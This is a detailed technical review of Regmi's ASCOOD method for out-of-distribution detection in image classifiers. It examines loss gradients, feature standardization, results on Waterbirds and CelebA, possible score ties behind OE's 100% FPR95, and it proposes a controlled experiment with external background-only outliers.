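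$$\mathrm{KL}(U\,\|\,p) = -\log K - \frac{1}{K}\sum_j \log p_j \;\;\Rightarrow\;\; \frac{\partial}{\partial z_k} = p_k - \frac{1}{K}$$

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,U) = \log K + \sum_j p_j \log p_j \;\;\Rightarrow\;\; \frac{\partial}{\partial z_k} = p_k\Big(\log p_k - \sum_j p_j \log p_j\Big)$$

$\mathrm{KL}(U\,\|\,p)$ is the original outlier exposure loss minus the constant $\log K$, so it trains the network identically. Both orders of the divergence are lowest for a uniform prediction, but their gradients differ greatly when the network is confident about an outlier. If a three-class network gives an outlier the probabilities 0.99, 0.005 and 0.005, the gradient on the largest logit is 0.66 for $\mathrm{KL}(U\,\|\,p)$ and only 0.05 for $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,U)$. The loss as printed, $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,U)$, would therefore barely correct the network on the outliers it gets most wrong.

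The error matters because Regmi uses the proposition to justify the next part of the method. Regmi argues that learning the classes should influence training more than the outliers do, since the network can't locate objects it hasn't learned to recognize. Suppose the network gives both an ID image and an outlier a probability of 99% for the same class, which is correct for the ID image. The gradient on that class's logit has a size of 0.01 for the ID image and 0.66 for the outlier. If both probabilities were 60%, the sizes would be 0.40 and 0.27, and the ID image would have more influence. Keeping the network's confidence low should therefore preserve this balance. With $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,U)$, the imbalance at 99% would be much smaller, so the argument fits the gradient in the proposition better than the loss printed above it, which may be a slip.

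### Feature vectors of a fixed length

A network can become more confident by producing longer feature vectors, because longer vectors lead to larger logits. ASCOOD prevents this by standardizing each feature vector $h$ before the final layer:

$$\tilde h = \sigma\,\frac{h - \mu_h}{\sigma_h}$$

Here $\mu_h$ and $\sigma_h$ are the mean and standard deviation of the $m$ numbers in that one vector, and $\sigma$ is a constant, 0.5 in all the final experiments. By the definition of the standard deviation, the squared differences between the $m$ numbers and their mean add up to $(m-1)\,\sigma_h^2$. Standardizing multiplies each difference by $\sigma/\sigma_h$, so the length of the result is

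$$\lVert \tilde h \rVert = \frac{\sigma}{\sigma_h}\cdot \sigma_h\sqrt{m-1} = \sigma\sqrt{m-1}$$

For example, the vector (1, 2, 3, 6) has a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 2.16, so it becomes (−0.46, −0.23, 0, 0.69). Its length is $0.5\sqrt{3} \approx 0.87$. The vector (10, 20, 30, 60) gives the same result. Regmi calls $\sigma\sqrt{m-1}$ an upper bound on the length, but the proof shows that the length always equals it. For the 512 features of a ResNet-18, the length is 11.3. The network's confidence still has no fixed limit, because the weights of the final layer can grow.

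Standardizing made a large difference on the fine-grained datasets. All three rows use the same outliers and the uniform target.

| Feature vectors | Aircraft, FPR95 | Car, FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 55.21% | 54.89% |
| Scaled to length 1 | 54.30% | 51.86% |
| Standardized | 47.94% | 40.76% |

Without standardizing the features, training with the outliers barely improved FPR95 on Car over an ordinary network (54.89% against 56.25%), although AUROC rose by more than three points. Most of ASCOOD's FPR95 gain on Car depends on standardizing. The smallest outlier weight Regmi tried on Car, $\lambda = 0.1$, already gave an FPR95 of 45.46%. A test with standardized features and no outliers would show how much of the gain requires outliers.

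Regmi concludes that standardizing feature vectors works better than scaling them to length 1, as earlier methods did. On CIFAR-100, standardizing gave 29.90% and scaling to length 1 gave 40.81%. But standardizing both subtracts the mean and makes the vectors much longer (22.6 instead of 1 for the 2,048 features of a ResNet-50), so the comparison doesn't show which change helped. Length alone may matter a lot, since lowering $\sigma$ from 0.5 to 0.1, which shortens the vectors, clearly worsened detection on both Waterbirds and CelebA. A fair test would give both kinds of vector the same length.

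Standardized features also worked badly with the energy loss, giving an FPR95 of 58.70% on Aircraft and 58.84% on Car. On Aircraft, even conventional detection fell almost to chance, with an AUROC of 53.51%. This may be because the energy depends on the overall size of the logits, and a fixed feature length restricts that size.

### Results on fine-grained and conventional OOD

Regmi compared ASCOOD with outlier exposure (OE) and MixOE, which blends outliers with training images. For outliers, OE and MixOE used scene photographs from the SUN dataset on Aircraft and Car, and Tiny ImageNet images on CIFAR. The OOD test images for Aircraft and Car show held-out models, 10 of aircraft and 46 of cars. The CIFAR figures are averages over five conventional test sets. All figures are FPR95, and "best rule" means the scoring rule Regmi selected for ASCOOD on each dataset.

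| Training set | No outliers, MSP | OE | MixOE | ASCOOD, MSP | ASCOOD, best rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 63.79% | 56.82% | 70.61% | 52.97% | 47.94% |
| Car | 58.17% | 60.30% | 42.04% | 51.37% | 40.76% |
| CIFAR-10 | 29.94% | 19.50% | 52.09% | 9.24% | 7.69% |
| CIFAR-100 | 57.49% | 46.82% | 68.76% | 33.12% | 29.90% |

ASCOOD's training improved detection on all four datasets by 7 to 24 points even with plain MSP scoring, though on Car the scoring rule contributed more than the training. ASCOOD's lead over its nearest competitors on the fine-grained datasets was small. It still accepted about 48% of the unfamiliar aircraft, compared with 50.81% for GEN, a post-hoc rule that requires no retraining, although ASCOOD's AUROC was three points higher. On Car, it accepted about 41% of the unfamiliar cars, and MixOE came within 1.3 points.

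On the CIFAR benchmarks, the gap between OE and ASCOOD varied widely by test set. On CIFAR-10, OE was better at detecting house numbers (2.69% against ASCOOD's 6.73%), and the two were about equal on textures. ASCOOD's average lead came mainly from handwritten digits (1.37% against OE's 33.29%) and the scene photographs in iSUN (0.94% against OE's 37.95%). On CIFAR-100, ASCOOD beat OE on all five test sets, but iSUN accounts for more than half of its average lead, and OE's result there varied by 20 points between runs.

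Other external outliers would probably have made a stronger baseline, since Jiang and colleagues found that OE's results on CIFAR-100 depend heavily on the pool of outliers. Near-OOD images, which for CIFAR-10 come from CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, allow a more direct comparison. Regmi reports an FPR95 of 26.16% for ASCOOD with MSP, a clear improvement on 48.17% for an ordinary network. Wan and colleagues, whose ordinary network had exactly the same FPR95 and accuracy, got 19.84% with the uniform target and TIN-597 outliers. Those outliers may have helped on the Tiny ImageNet half of the test, because both sets come from shrunken ImageNet pictures. Regmi trained OE on Tiny ImageNet and so left it out of the near-OOD comparison.

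### ImageNet-100 and Dream-OOD

Regmi used the energy score to compare ASCOOD with Dream-OOD, which generates outliers with Stable Diffusion, on 100 ImageNet classes. The preprint's full results also include NPOS, which samples outliers as feature vectors, but the main table of the conference paper does not.

| Method | iNaturalist | Textures | OpenImage-O | Average FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dream-OOD | 14.47% | 60.73% | 32.67% | 35.96% |
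| ASCOOD | 18.11% | 25.20% | 26.04% | 23.12% |
| NPOS | 11.13% | 11.80% | 27.60% | 16.84% |

ASCOOD's average is almost 13 points better than Dream-OOD's, but textures account for nearly all of the difference. On the other two test sets, which contain photographs of plants, animals and varied objects, ASCOOD averages 22.1% and Dream-OOD 23.6%. NPOS did better than both overall, and a post-hoc rule called FDBD reached 25.41% without any outliers. ASCOOD's practical advantage over Dream-OOD is that it needs no diffusion model and makes its outliers during training.

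Regmi also reports that ASCOOD had the highest AUROC on SSB-Hard, a set of ImageNet classes chosen to be difficult, with 83.91% against 83.30% for Dream-OOD. According to the preprint, the 83.91% came from a version trained with the energy loss. The version in the table above, trained with the uniform target, reached 81.66%.

### Accuracy and failures

ASCOOD costs little accuracy on ordinary test images:

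| Training set | Ordinary training | ASCOOD |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-100 | 87.33% | 87.27% |
| CIFAR-100 | 77.25% | 76.63% |
| CIFAR-10 | 95.06% | 94.95% |
| Car | 92.73% | 94.20% |
| Aircraft | 87.85% | 89.61% |

These figures don't cover covariate shift, where Li and colleagues found the largest losses from outlier exposure. The risk could be greater for ASCOOD because its outliers are damaged pictures of familiar objects. A network trained to give low confidence to a truck with shuffled pixels may also give low confidence to a truck photographed through rain or by a faulty camera.

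Adding the gradient, the central idea of the method, did not work well on CIFAR-100. Regmi tested four kinds of outlier there, with several settings each. The ranges show the lowest and highest average FPR95.

| Outliers | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Influential pixels shuffled | 7.84–8.88% | 29.90–35.43% |
| Random pixels shuffled | 7.69–10.28% | 34.15–36.60% |
| Gradient added | 9.28–10.43% | 39.23–48.22% |
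| Gaussian noise added | 8.61–13.90% | 42.64–53.82% |

On CIFAR-100, the best setting for gradient outliers was worse than the worst setting for random shuffling. Regmi suggests that the network, which is only about 77% accurate, hasn't learned the classes well enough for its gradients to locate the objects. This cannot be the whole explanation, because shuffling the pixels that the same gradients identified as influential gave the best result of all. Adding the gradient was also slightly worse than random shuffling on CIFAR-10, where accuracy is 95%.

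The kind of test may matter more. Conventional OOD images differ from the training data in obvious ways, so the network may not need outliers that closely resemble ID images. Results on Car fit this explanation. Shuffled pixels did better on conventional OOD images, with an FPR95 of about 2% against about 4% for gradient outliers, but gradient outliers did better on unfamiliar cars. On Aircraft, gradient outliers were slightly better on both kinds of test.

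The outliers can also be given too much weight. Raising the weight $\lambda$ from 1 to 10 on Car brought FPR95 to 99.99% and AUROC to exactly 50%, which suggests that the network gave nearly every image the same score. On Aircraft, AUROC fell from 89.75% to 78.79%. The 94.00% accuracy that Regmi lists for the Car network trained with $\lambda = 10$ is hard to believe, because all six accuracy figures in that table, including their standard deviations, also appear in a table for a different experiment, which varied the share of the gradient that ASCOOD keeps. They were probably copied by mistake, so the effect of a heavy outlier weight on accuracy is unknown.

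## Do external outliers lack the spurious features?

Regmi attributes ASCOOD's results on spurious OOD partly to its outliers being altered training images, which may keep the spurious features. An outlier made from a waterbird on a lake, for example, may still show the lake. External outliers, by contrast, "may either lack spurious features" or, when MixOE blends them with training images, degrade those features more.

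The table shows results on spurious OOD inputs, which are scenes without birds for Waterbirds and images of bald men for CelebA. OE and MixOE used photographs of cars as their external outliers.

| Method | Outliers | Waterbirds, FPR95 | Waterbirds, AUROC | CelebA, FPR95 | CelebA, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | None | 60.41% | 77.18% | 56.00% | 82.53% |
| VOS | Sampled feature vectors | 57.66% | 78.65% | 54.67% | 82.56% |
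| NPOS | Sampled feature vectors | 42.88% | 89.01% | 54.35% | 82.06% |
| MixOE | Cars blended with training images | 42.13% | 88.09% | 77.52% | 74.31% |
| OE | Cars | 33.26% | 92.63% | 100.00% | 70.24% |
| ASCOOD | Altered training images | 11.37% | 97.48% | 42.62% | 86.50% |

On Waterbirds, all five methods did better than the ordinary network, and ASCOOD did best by a wide margin. On CelebA, VOS and NPOS did about as well as the ordinary network, and the two methods with external outliers did clearly worse.

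OE beat VOS and NPOS on Waterbirds, so being synthetic is not enough to make outliers useful. VOS and NPOS sample their outliers around the feature vectors of training images. Those vectors reflect the lakes and forests as well as the birds, yet OE did better with photographs of cars. Outliers are also not always necessary. Relation, a scoring rule that needs no retraining, reached an FPR95 of 31.71% on Waterbirds, though its AUROC was lower than OE's. On CelebA, CIDER, which pulls each class's features closer together without using outliers, had an AUROC of 85.35%, close to ASCOOD's.

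### Why an empty lake should work better than a car

The earlier model of a waterbird classifier makes the argument more exact. As before, $b$ describes the bird and $w$ the background. The log-odds of "waterbird" are

$$s = \beta_b\, b + \beta_w\, w$$

where the weights $\beta_b$ and $\beta_w$ are both 2 after ordinary training. With two classes, the derivative of the OE loss with respect to $s$ is $\operatorname{sigmoid}(s) - \tfrac{1}{2}$, so its derivatives with respect to the two weights are

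$$\frac{\partial L_{\text{OE}}}{\partial \beta_b} = \big(\operatorname{sigmoid}(s) - \tfrac{1}{2}\big)\, b, \qquad \frac{\partial L_{\text{OE}}}{\partial \beta_w} = \big(\operatorname{sigmoid}(s) - \tfrac{1}{2}\big)\, w$$

A car in a garage has $b = w = 0$. The network already gives it 50%, and both derivatives are zero, so training on it doesn't change the weights. An empty lake has $b = 0$ and $w = 1$. The network gives it 88%, so the derivative is 0.38 for the background weight and 0 for the bird weight. Training on empty lakes therefore reduces the network's reliance on the background without changing its use of the bird.

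If an outlier still shows the bird clearly, $b = w = 1$ and both derivatives are 0.48, so training weakens the two weights equally. It also weakens them equally on a half-and-half MixOE blend, where both features are at half strength. Regmi's point about degradation therefore needs a correction, because even a lake at full strength is of little use if the bird is equally clear, and a faint lake would still be useful if the bird were fainter.

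The model supports Regmi's argument but predicts too large an effect. It predicts that OE would not improve detection of empty scenes at all if cars contained neither feature, but OE's AUROC on Waterbirds was 15 points higher than that of an ordinary network with MSP. One explanation is that many photographs of cars also show grass, trees or sky. Another is that a deep network can learn to be confident only when a bird is present, which the model's simple sum cannot express. A network that learned this rule from cars could apply it to empty lakes, which also lack birds.

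If the scenery in the car photographs was responsible, OE should have improved detection more on empty land than on empty water. Regmi gives one figure for both kinds of scene, so the results cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

### Shuffling more and more of the image

The best evidence for Regmi's explanation comes from a test on Waterbirds that varied only the outliers. In the preprint, Regmi made the outliers by shuffling a share of each training image's pixels, either those that most influenced the network's prediction or random ones. The table shows FPR95 for most of the shares tested.

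| Pixels shuffled | Spurious OOD, influential | Spurious OOD, random | Conventional OOD, influential | Conventional OOD, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 13.21% | 19.48% | 15.36% | 22.53% |
| 10% | 14.80% | 24.32% | 16.58% | 25.95% |
| 20% | 20.91% | 30.23% | 21.51% | 28.52% |
| 30% | 28.02% | 32.43% | 27.43% | 31.27% |
| 100% | 45.16% | 45.16% | 36.05% | 36.05% |

Shuffling all the pixels in an image keeps the lake's colours but loses the shoreline, waves and trees. As the background disappeared, the share of empty scenes the network accepted rose from 13% to 45%. Regmi concludes that outliers need to preserve the background when it is strongly correlated with the label.

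But shuffling also makes the outliers easier to recognize, which could hurt detection of any OOD input. The conventional columns help separate these effects because the conventional test images do not share the training set's backgrounds. With influential pixels, FPR95 rose by 21 points on conventional OOD and by 32 on spurious OOD, so about two thirds of the increase on spurious OOD did not come from shared backgrounds. The other 11 points fit Regmi's explanation, and random pixels give a similar difference of 12 points. This subtraction is rough, since a point of FPR95 need not mean the same on both tests, but the difference is large compared with the variation between runs.

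Choosing pixels by influence also helped about equally on both kinds of OOD. With 5% of the pixels shuffled, it lowered FPR95 by 6 points on spurious OOD and 7 on conventional, so erasing the object more precisely seems to make better outliers in general.

A clearer effect appears when the outliers are made by adding the gradient to the image, the method ASCOOD finally used on Waterbirds. The constant $\alpha$ sets how strongly the gradient changes the image. With $\alpha$ fixed at 10 instead of 300, FPR95 roughly doubled on spurious OOD images, which are empty scenes, from 17.92% to 35.73%. On conventional OOD images it rose only from 15.47% to 18.41%.

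According to Regmi, outliers made with a very small $\alpha$ overlap heavily with the training images in feature space, which suggests that the network still recognizes the birds in them. If so, the result agrees with the two-feature model, in which an outlier with a clear bird weakens both weights without favouring the bird over the background. ASCOOD's final version lowers $\alpha$ from 300 to 30 during training, which gave the 11.37% in the first table.

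Gaussian noise, which affects both the bird and the background, also did poorly on Waterbirds. Its best FPR95 on spurious OOD was 36.48%. With the least noise, FPR95 was 77.37%, worse than the 60.41% of an ordinary network with MSP. This is probably because the network was learning to be unsure about training images that had barely changed.

In these tests, outliers made from Waterbirds images worked best when they kept the background but not the bird. The tests don't establish whether external outliers do worse because they lack the background.

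### OE on both kinds of OOD

If the missing lakes and forests were the main reason for OE's weaker results on Waterbirds, OE should trail ASCOOD by more on empty scenes than on conventional OOD data. Regmi tested the same methods on five conventional datasets, covering varied objects, scenes, textures, plants and animals. The comparison below uses AUROC because OE's FPR95 has a problem, described in the next part.

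| Method | Spurious OOD | Conventional OOD | ASCOOD's lead, spurious | ASCOOD's lead, conventional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 77.18% | 79.84% | 20.3 points | 18.2 points |
| VOS | 78.65% | 80.13% | 18.8 points | 17.9 points |
| NPOS | 89.01% | 96.01% | 8.5 points | 2.0 points |
| MixOE | 88.09% | 89.69% | 9.4 points | 8.4 points |
| OE | 92.63% | 92.35% | 4.9 points | 5.7 points |
| ASCOOD | 97.48% | 98.04% | – | – |

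OE trailed ASCOOD by slightly more on conventional OOD, where the spurious features play no direct part. From Regmi's explanation, we would expect OE to do well on conventional images and much worse on empty scenes. NPOS shows that pattern, but it does not use external outliers.

A simpler explanation for OE's results is that the car photographs lack variety. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich found in 2018 that outliers need to cover many kinds of object, and cars are only one. OE's AUROC was 98.02% on textures and 96.28% on scenes, but only 82.48% on the plants and animals of iNaturalist. Training a network to make low-confidence predictions on cars may not lower its confidence on a flower in a forest.

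This does not rule out Regmi's explanation. OE could do poorly on conventional images because cars are too narrow a category, and on empty scenes because car images lack lakes. But a single weakness would explain both results, and nothing in the experiment favors two separate causes.

MixOE's results are also hard to explain by degradation alone. MixOE did worse than OE on empty scenes, even though its blends contain at least some of the lakes and OE's car images contain few or none. The labels are a more likely cause. As an earlier section showed, a half-and-half blend of a waterbird and a car has a target of 75% for "waterbird", so training on it does little to make the network unsure about water.

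### OE's 100% false positive rate

On CelebA, OE had an FPR95 of exactly 100% in every run but an AUROC of 70.24%. A detector that does this badly at one threshold seems unlikely to do so much better than chance overall, but tied scores could explain both figures. This is an inference from the published figures, since Regmi does not discuss the result.

The scoring rule was probably ODIN, the variant of MSP that adjusts the logits and the image. Regmi labels OE and MixOE as scored with ODIN in the tables for conventional OOD, though not in those for spurious OOD. With two classes and a gap of $g$ between the logits, the largest probability is

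$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-g/T}}$$

where $T$ is the temperature. Computers usually store such numbers in 32 bits, which cannot represent values between 1 and about 0.99999994. At a temperature of 1, every image with a gap above about 17 therefore gets a score of exactly 1, whether the true gap is 18 or 40.

Suppose this happens to 70 of 100 ID images and 30 of 100 images of bald men, and that the detector orders the remaining images no better than chance. Of the 10,000 pairs, the detector orders 4,900 correctly because only the ID image has a score of 1. Another 2,100 pairs are tied at 1, and AUROC counts each tie as half. In a further 2,100 pairs, both images score below 1, and the detector orders half of these pairs correctly. AUROC is therefore $(4{,}900 + 1{,}050 + 1{,}050)/10{,}000 = 70\%$.

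Regmi's description of FPR95 fits the convention in which the threshold catches 95% of OOD images. To catch 95 of the bald men, this detector must flag some with a score of 1. It must then flag every other image with that score too, which means flagging everything, so its false positive rate is 100%. If the threshold instead accepted 95% of ID images, the same scores would give an FPR95 of about 88%.

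Other results fit this explanation. ODIN without outliers also had an FPR95 of exactly 100% on spurious OOD data for both datasets, with AUROCs of 84.88% and 71.20%. On the iNaturalist images, OE's FPR95 for the Waterbirds network averaged 79.86% with a standard deviation of 28.48 points. Three runs of 100%, 100% and 39.58% would give this mean and standard deviation, which suggests that only some runs reached the ceiling.

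The explanation holds only if the temperature was tuned to a low value. At a temperature of 1,000, which is common for ODIN, a gap of 17 gives a score of only 50.4%, and ties would be rare. A histogram of the scores would show whether many are tied.

If the scores were tied, the 100% is weak evidence about the outliers. Regmi's claim of a 57% improvement over OE on CelebA would also be unreliable, because it compares 42.62% with that 100%. AUROC is a better basis for comparison, although ties can distort it too by hiding real differences between images.

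### How much the scoring rule contributes

ASCOOD also used ODIN on both datasets, and the preprint gives its results with plain MSP. Comparing the two scoring rules shows how much of ASCOOD's advantage depends on which one is used.

| Training | Scoring rule | Waterbirds, FPR95 | Waterbirds, AUROC | CelebA, FPR95 | CelebA, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | MSP | 60.41% | 77.18% | 56.00% | 82.53% |
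| Ordinary | ODIN | 100.00% | 84.88% | 100.00% | 71.20% |
| OE | Probably ODIN | 33.26% | 92.63% | 100.00% | 70.24% |
| ASCOOD | MSP | 24.11% | 90.75% | 49.56% | 83.30% |
| ASCOOD | ODIN | 11.37% | 97.48% | 42.62% | 86.50% |

On Waterbirds, ASCOOD's training raised AUROC by almost 14 points with MSP. Switching from MSP to ODIN added another 7 points, which is more than ASCOOD's 5-point lead over OE, so with MSP, ASCOOD's AUROC was lower than the one reported for OE.

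On CelebA, ASCOOD with MSP raised AUROC by less than one point over the ordinary network, whose results varied by more than a point between runs. FPR95 fell by 6 points, so the training probably had some effect, but most of the AUROC gain appeared only with ODIN.

ODIN may suit ASCOOD better because ASCOOD standardizes its features. For the ResNet-18 used here, every feature vector has a length of 11.3. For a logit gap of 17, the difference between the two classes' weight vectors must have a length of at least 1.5, even if it points in the same direction as the image's feature vector. That is possible, but an ordinary network can also reach such a gap with longer feature vectors. ASCOOD may therefore avoid many of the ties that seem to have affected OE, for a reason unrelated to lakes or faces.

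For ASCOOD on these two datasets, Regmi also tuned ODIN more thoroughly than usual, trying seven image perturbation strengths instead of the two in the standard OpenOOD procedure. The search maximized AUROC on a validation set of OOD images. ASCOOD needs no external data to make its outliers or train on them, but its reported results depend on example OOD images to set the scoring rule.

### Faces without hair

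CelebA appears to give the strongest support for Regmi's explanation. OE detected conventional OOD inputs there almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 99.96%, but reached only 70.24% on bald men. Because cars do not have faces, a network can learn to be unsure about them by checking whether an image shows a face, but this check does not help it detect a bald man.

If OE also used ODIN, the right baseline is the ordinary network with ODIN, which had an AUROC of 71.20% on bald men. OE's results varied by almost 4 points between runs, so the car photographs seem to have had no effect on detecting bald men, although a comparison with MSP suggests they did harm. The two-feature model predicts no effect from an outlier with neither relevant feature. It may also explain why OE helped on Waterbirds but not on CelebA, since the car photographs share some scenery with the bird photographs but nothing with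 portraits.

The contrast with conventional OOD is less informative than it looks, because the conventional test was easy for every method. An ordinary network with MSP had an AUROC of 96.69% on that test. NPOS reached 99.93%, but did no better than MSP on bald men.

ASCOOD's own outliers on CelebA do not fit the explanation well. The best ones came from adding Gaussian noise to the whole image, which does not single out the hair. Regmi compared four kinds of outlier:

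| Outliers | Best setting | FPR95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise added | Strength 0.1 | 42.62% | 86.50% |
| Gradient added | $\alpha$ from 50 to 30 | 46.61% | 84.12% |
| Influential pixels shuffled | 5% of pixels | 47.27% | 85.37% |
| Random pixels shuffled | 5% of pixels | 52.79% | 84.77% |

If the aim were to remove the hair and keep the rest of the face, the gradient should have worked better than noise. Regmi suggests that noisy training images are also challenging outliers because they come from ID data. That is plausible, but it is a different explanation from preserving the spurious feature, and it doesn't explain why noise was the best choice on CelebA and one of the worst on Waterbirds.

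FPR95 depended heavily on the noise strength. It was 76.83% at 0.01, 49.30% at 0.05 and 52.90% at 0.5. With gradient outliers on CelebA, it also varied with $\alpha$, between 46.61% and 55.03%, with standard deviations of up to 8 points. Some of these settings were therefore hardly distinguishable from an ordinary network with MSP.

Shuffling more pixels again made detection worse, and FPR95 was 62.05% with all pixels shuffled. However, the published results for influential and random pixels are identical at both 20% and 30%, including the standard deviations. This is probably a copying error, since the two methods should only match at 100%, where both shuffle every pixel. Shuffling is also a poor way to erase hair colour, because grey pixels stay grey when moved.

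### Other differences between ASCOOD and OE

Standardizing the features affects detection apart from any effect it may have on ties. The constant $\sigma$ sets the length of the feature vectors, and Regmi varied it on Waterbirds while keeping the same kind of outlier. FPR95 was 34.01% with $\sigma = 0.1$, 11.37% with 0.5 and 51.75% with 2.5. The result for 2.5 had a standard deviation of 31 points, so some runs probably failed badly. On CelebA with gradient outliers, the same three values of $\sigma$ gave 66.16%, 46.61% and 61.08%.

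A poor choice of $\sigma$ was thus enough to remove ASCOOD's entire advantage over OE on Waterbirds, although the outliers still came from training images with the right backgrounds. OE used ordinary features, and standardizing them might or might not improve its results. Without that test, the 22-point gap in FPR95 cannot be attributed to the outliers.

ASCOOD was also tried in more configurations than OE. For Waterbirds, the preprint reports more than 20 combinations of outlier type and settings, and the final version is the one with the lowest error on empty scenes. OE has only one result, with one external dataset. Picking the best of many results makes a method look somewhat better than it would on new data, but the gap on Waterbirds is too large for this to explain all of it.

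The test images on Waterbirds also favour ASCOOD. The training backgrounds and the empty test scenes both come from the Places dataset. Erasing a bird from a training image produces something close to an empty Places scene, so ASCOOD in effect trains on damaged examples of the test category. This is fair because the method uses only the training set, but the result may not carry over to other kinds of spurious OOD. A network that has learned to reject empty water may still classify the boat in Ming and colleagues' example with high confidence. ASCOOD's AUROC of 98.04% on conventional OOD is some evidence that it learned more than to recognize missing birds.

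The accuracy figures also don't show that ASCOOD made the network rely less on backgrounds. Accuracy was slightly lower with ASCOOD than with ordinary training, at 93.59% versus 93.72% on Waterbirds and 96.58% versus 96.72% on CelebA. A network that relied more on the bird and less on the background should do better on images of waterbirds over land, but Regmi gives only one accuracy figure per dataset, which could hide such an improvement.

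### What can be said for each side

ASCOOD makes outliers from the training images, so they will usually contain the spurious feature even if nobody has noticed it. In a real dataset, that feature might be a watermark or the lighting of a particular laboratory. Someone collecting external outliers for a bird classifier would have to realize that lakes are a problem before choosing to include empty lakes. ASCOOD would keep this practical advantage even if photographs of lakes worked just as well as its synthetic outliers.

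However, if the network relies mainly on the lake, ASCOOD may damage the lake and keep the bird. Waterbirds includes birds on mismatched backgrounds, and training on these images encourages the network to use the bird. The method might therefore do worse on a dataset without such exceptions, where spurious features are most harmful.

External images can also show lakes. A real photograph of an empty lake has the full background and no trace of a bird, whereas ASCOOD has to approximate this by damaging a training image. The deployment images discussed earlier could provide many such photographs. Regmi's results show that photographs of cars are poor outliers for these two tasks, but not how well a more suitable external collection would do.

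Regmi had a more suitable collection, the SUN scene photographs used as outliers for the aircraft and car classifiers. But SUN was one of the conventional test sets for Waterbirds, so using it as outliers there would have required a different test.

On Waterbirds, the evidence supports using outliers that keep the spurious feature but lose the object. It only weakly supports the claim that external outliers did worse because they lack spurious features. The comparison changed the outliers, the features and the tuning together, and OE trailed by about as much on images without the spurious features.

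### The missing experiment

A direct test would use external photographs of land and water without birds as the training outliers and keep everything else the same. Regmi's experiments do not include this test. The outliers should be different photographs from the test scenes, preferably from a different collection, so that the network cannot succeed by recognizing particular places or one dataset's image compression.

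At least four sets of outliers would be useful:

- The car photographs that Regmi used.
- Scenes without water or forest, such as rooms and city streets, from the same collection as the lakes and forests.
- Empty lakes and forests.
- ASCOOD's altered training images.

The second set is an important control, since lakes might work better than cars merely because scene photographs are more varied or look more like the test images. Comparing lakes with rooms from the same collection would isolate the effect of the shared background much better than comparing them with cars.

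Every set should be the same size and go through the same training, once with ordinary features and once with standardized ones. Each version should get the same amount of tuning for the outlier weight and other settings, and be scored by the same rules. Reporting the energy score alongside MSP and ODIN would help because it is not capped at 1 and would show whether ties are hiding differences. The experiment should also use several copies of Waterbirds, since their difficulty varies.

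If Regmi's explanation is right, lakes and forests should clearly beat the other scenes on spurious OOD but not on conventional OOD. If they also matched ASCOOD, the problem would be the choice of cars rather than the use of external data. If they did no better than rooms or streets, the missing spurious features would not explain OE's results. ASCOOD could also beat the real lakes, which would suggest that its outliers have another advantage, such as being closer to the training images.

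The test images should include empty scenes as well as boats and other objects pasted onto the training backgrounds. Some of the outliers should also contain pasted objects, so that the network cannot rely on traces of the pasting. Accuracy on waterbirds over land would show whether the outliers reduced the network's reliance on the background or only made it less confident about empty scenes.

For CelebA, the corresponding outliers would be portraits, from another collection, of people whose hat or helmet hides all their hair. Ordinary photographs without people would be the control.

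Another version could set the share of lakes and forests in a large, varied collection to 0%, 1%, 10% and 100%. Web collections contain some lakes by chance. If 1% were enough to make the network's confidence low on empty water, a broad external dataset might work without anyone first identifying the spurious feature.
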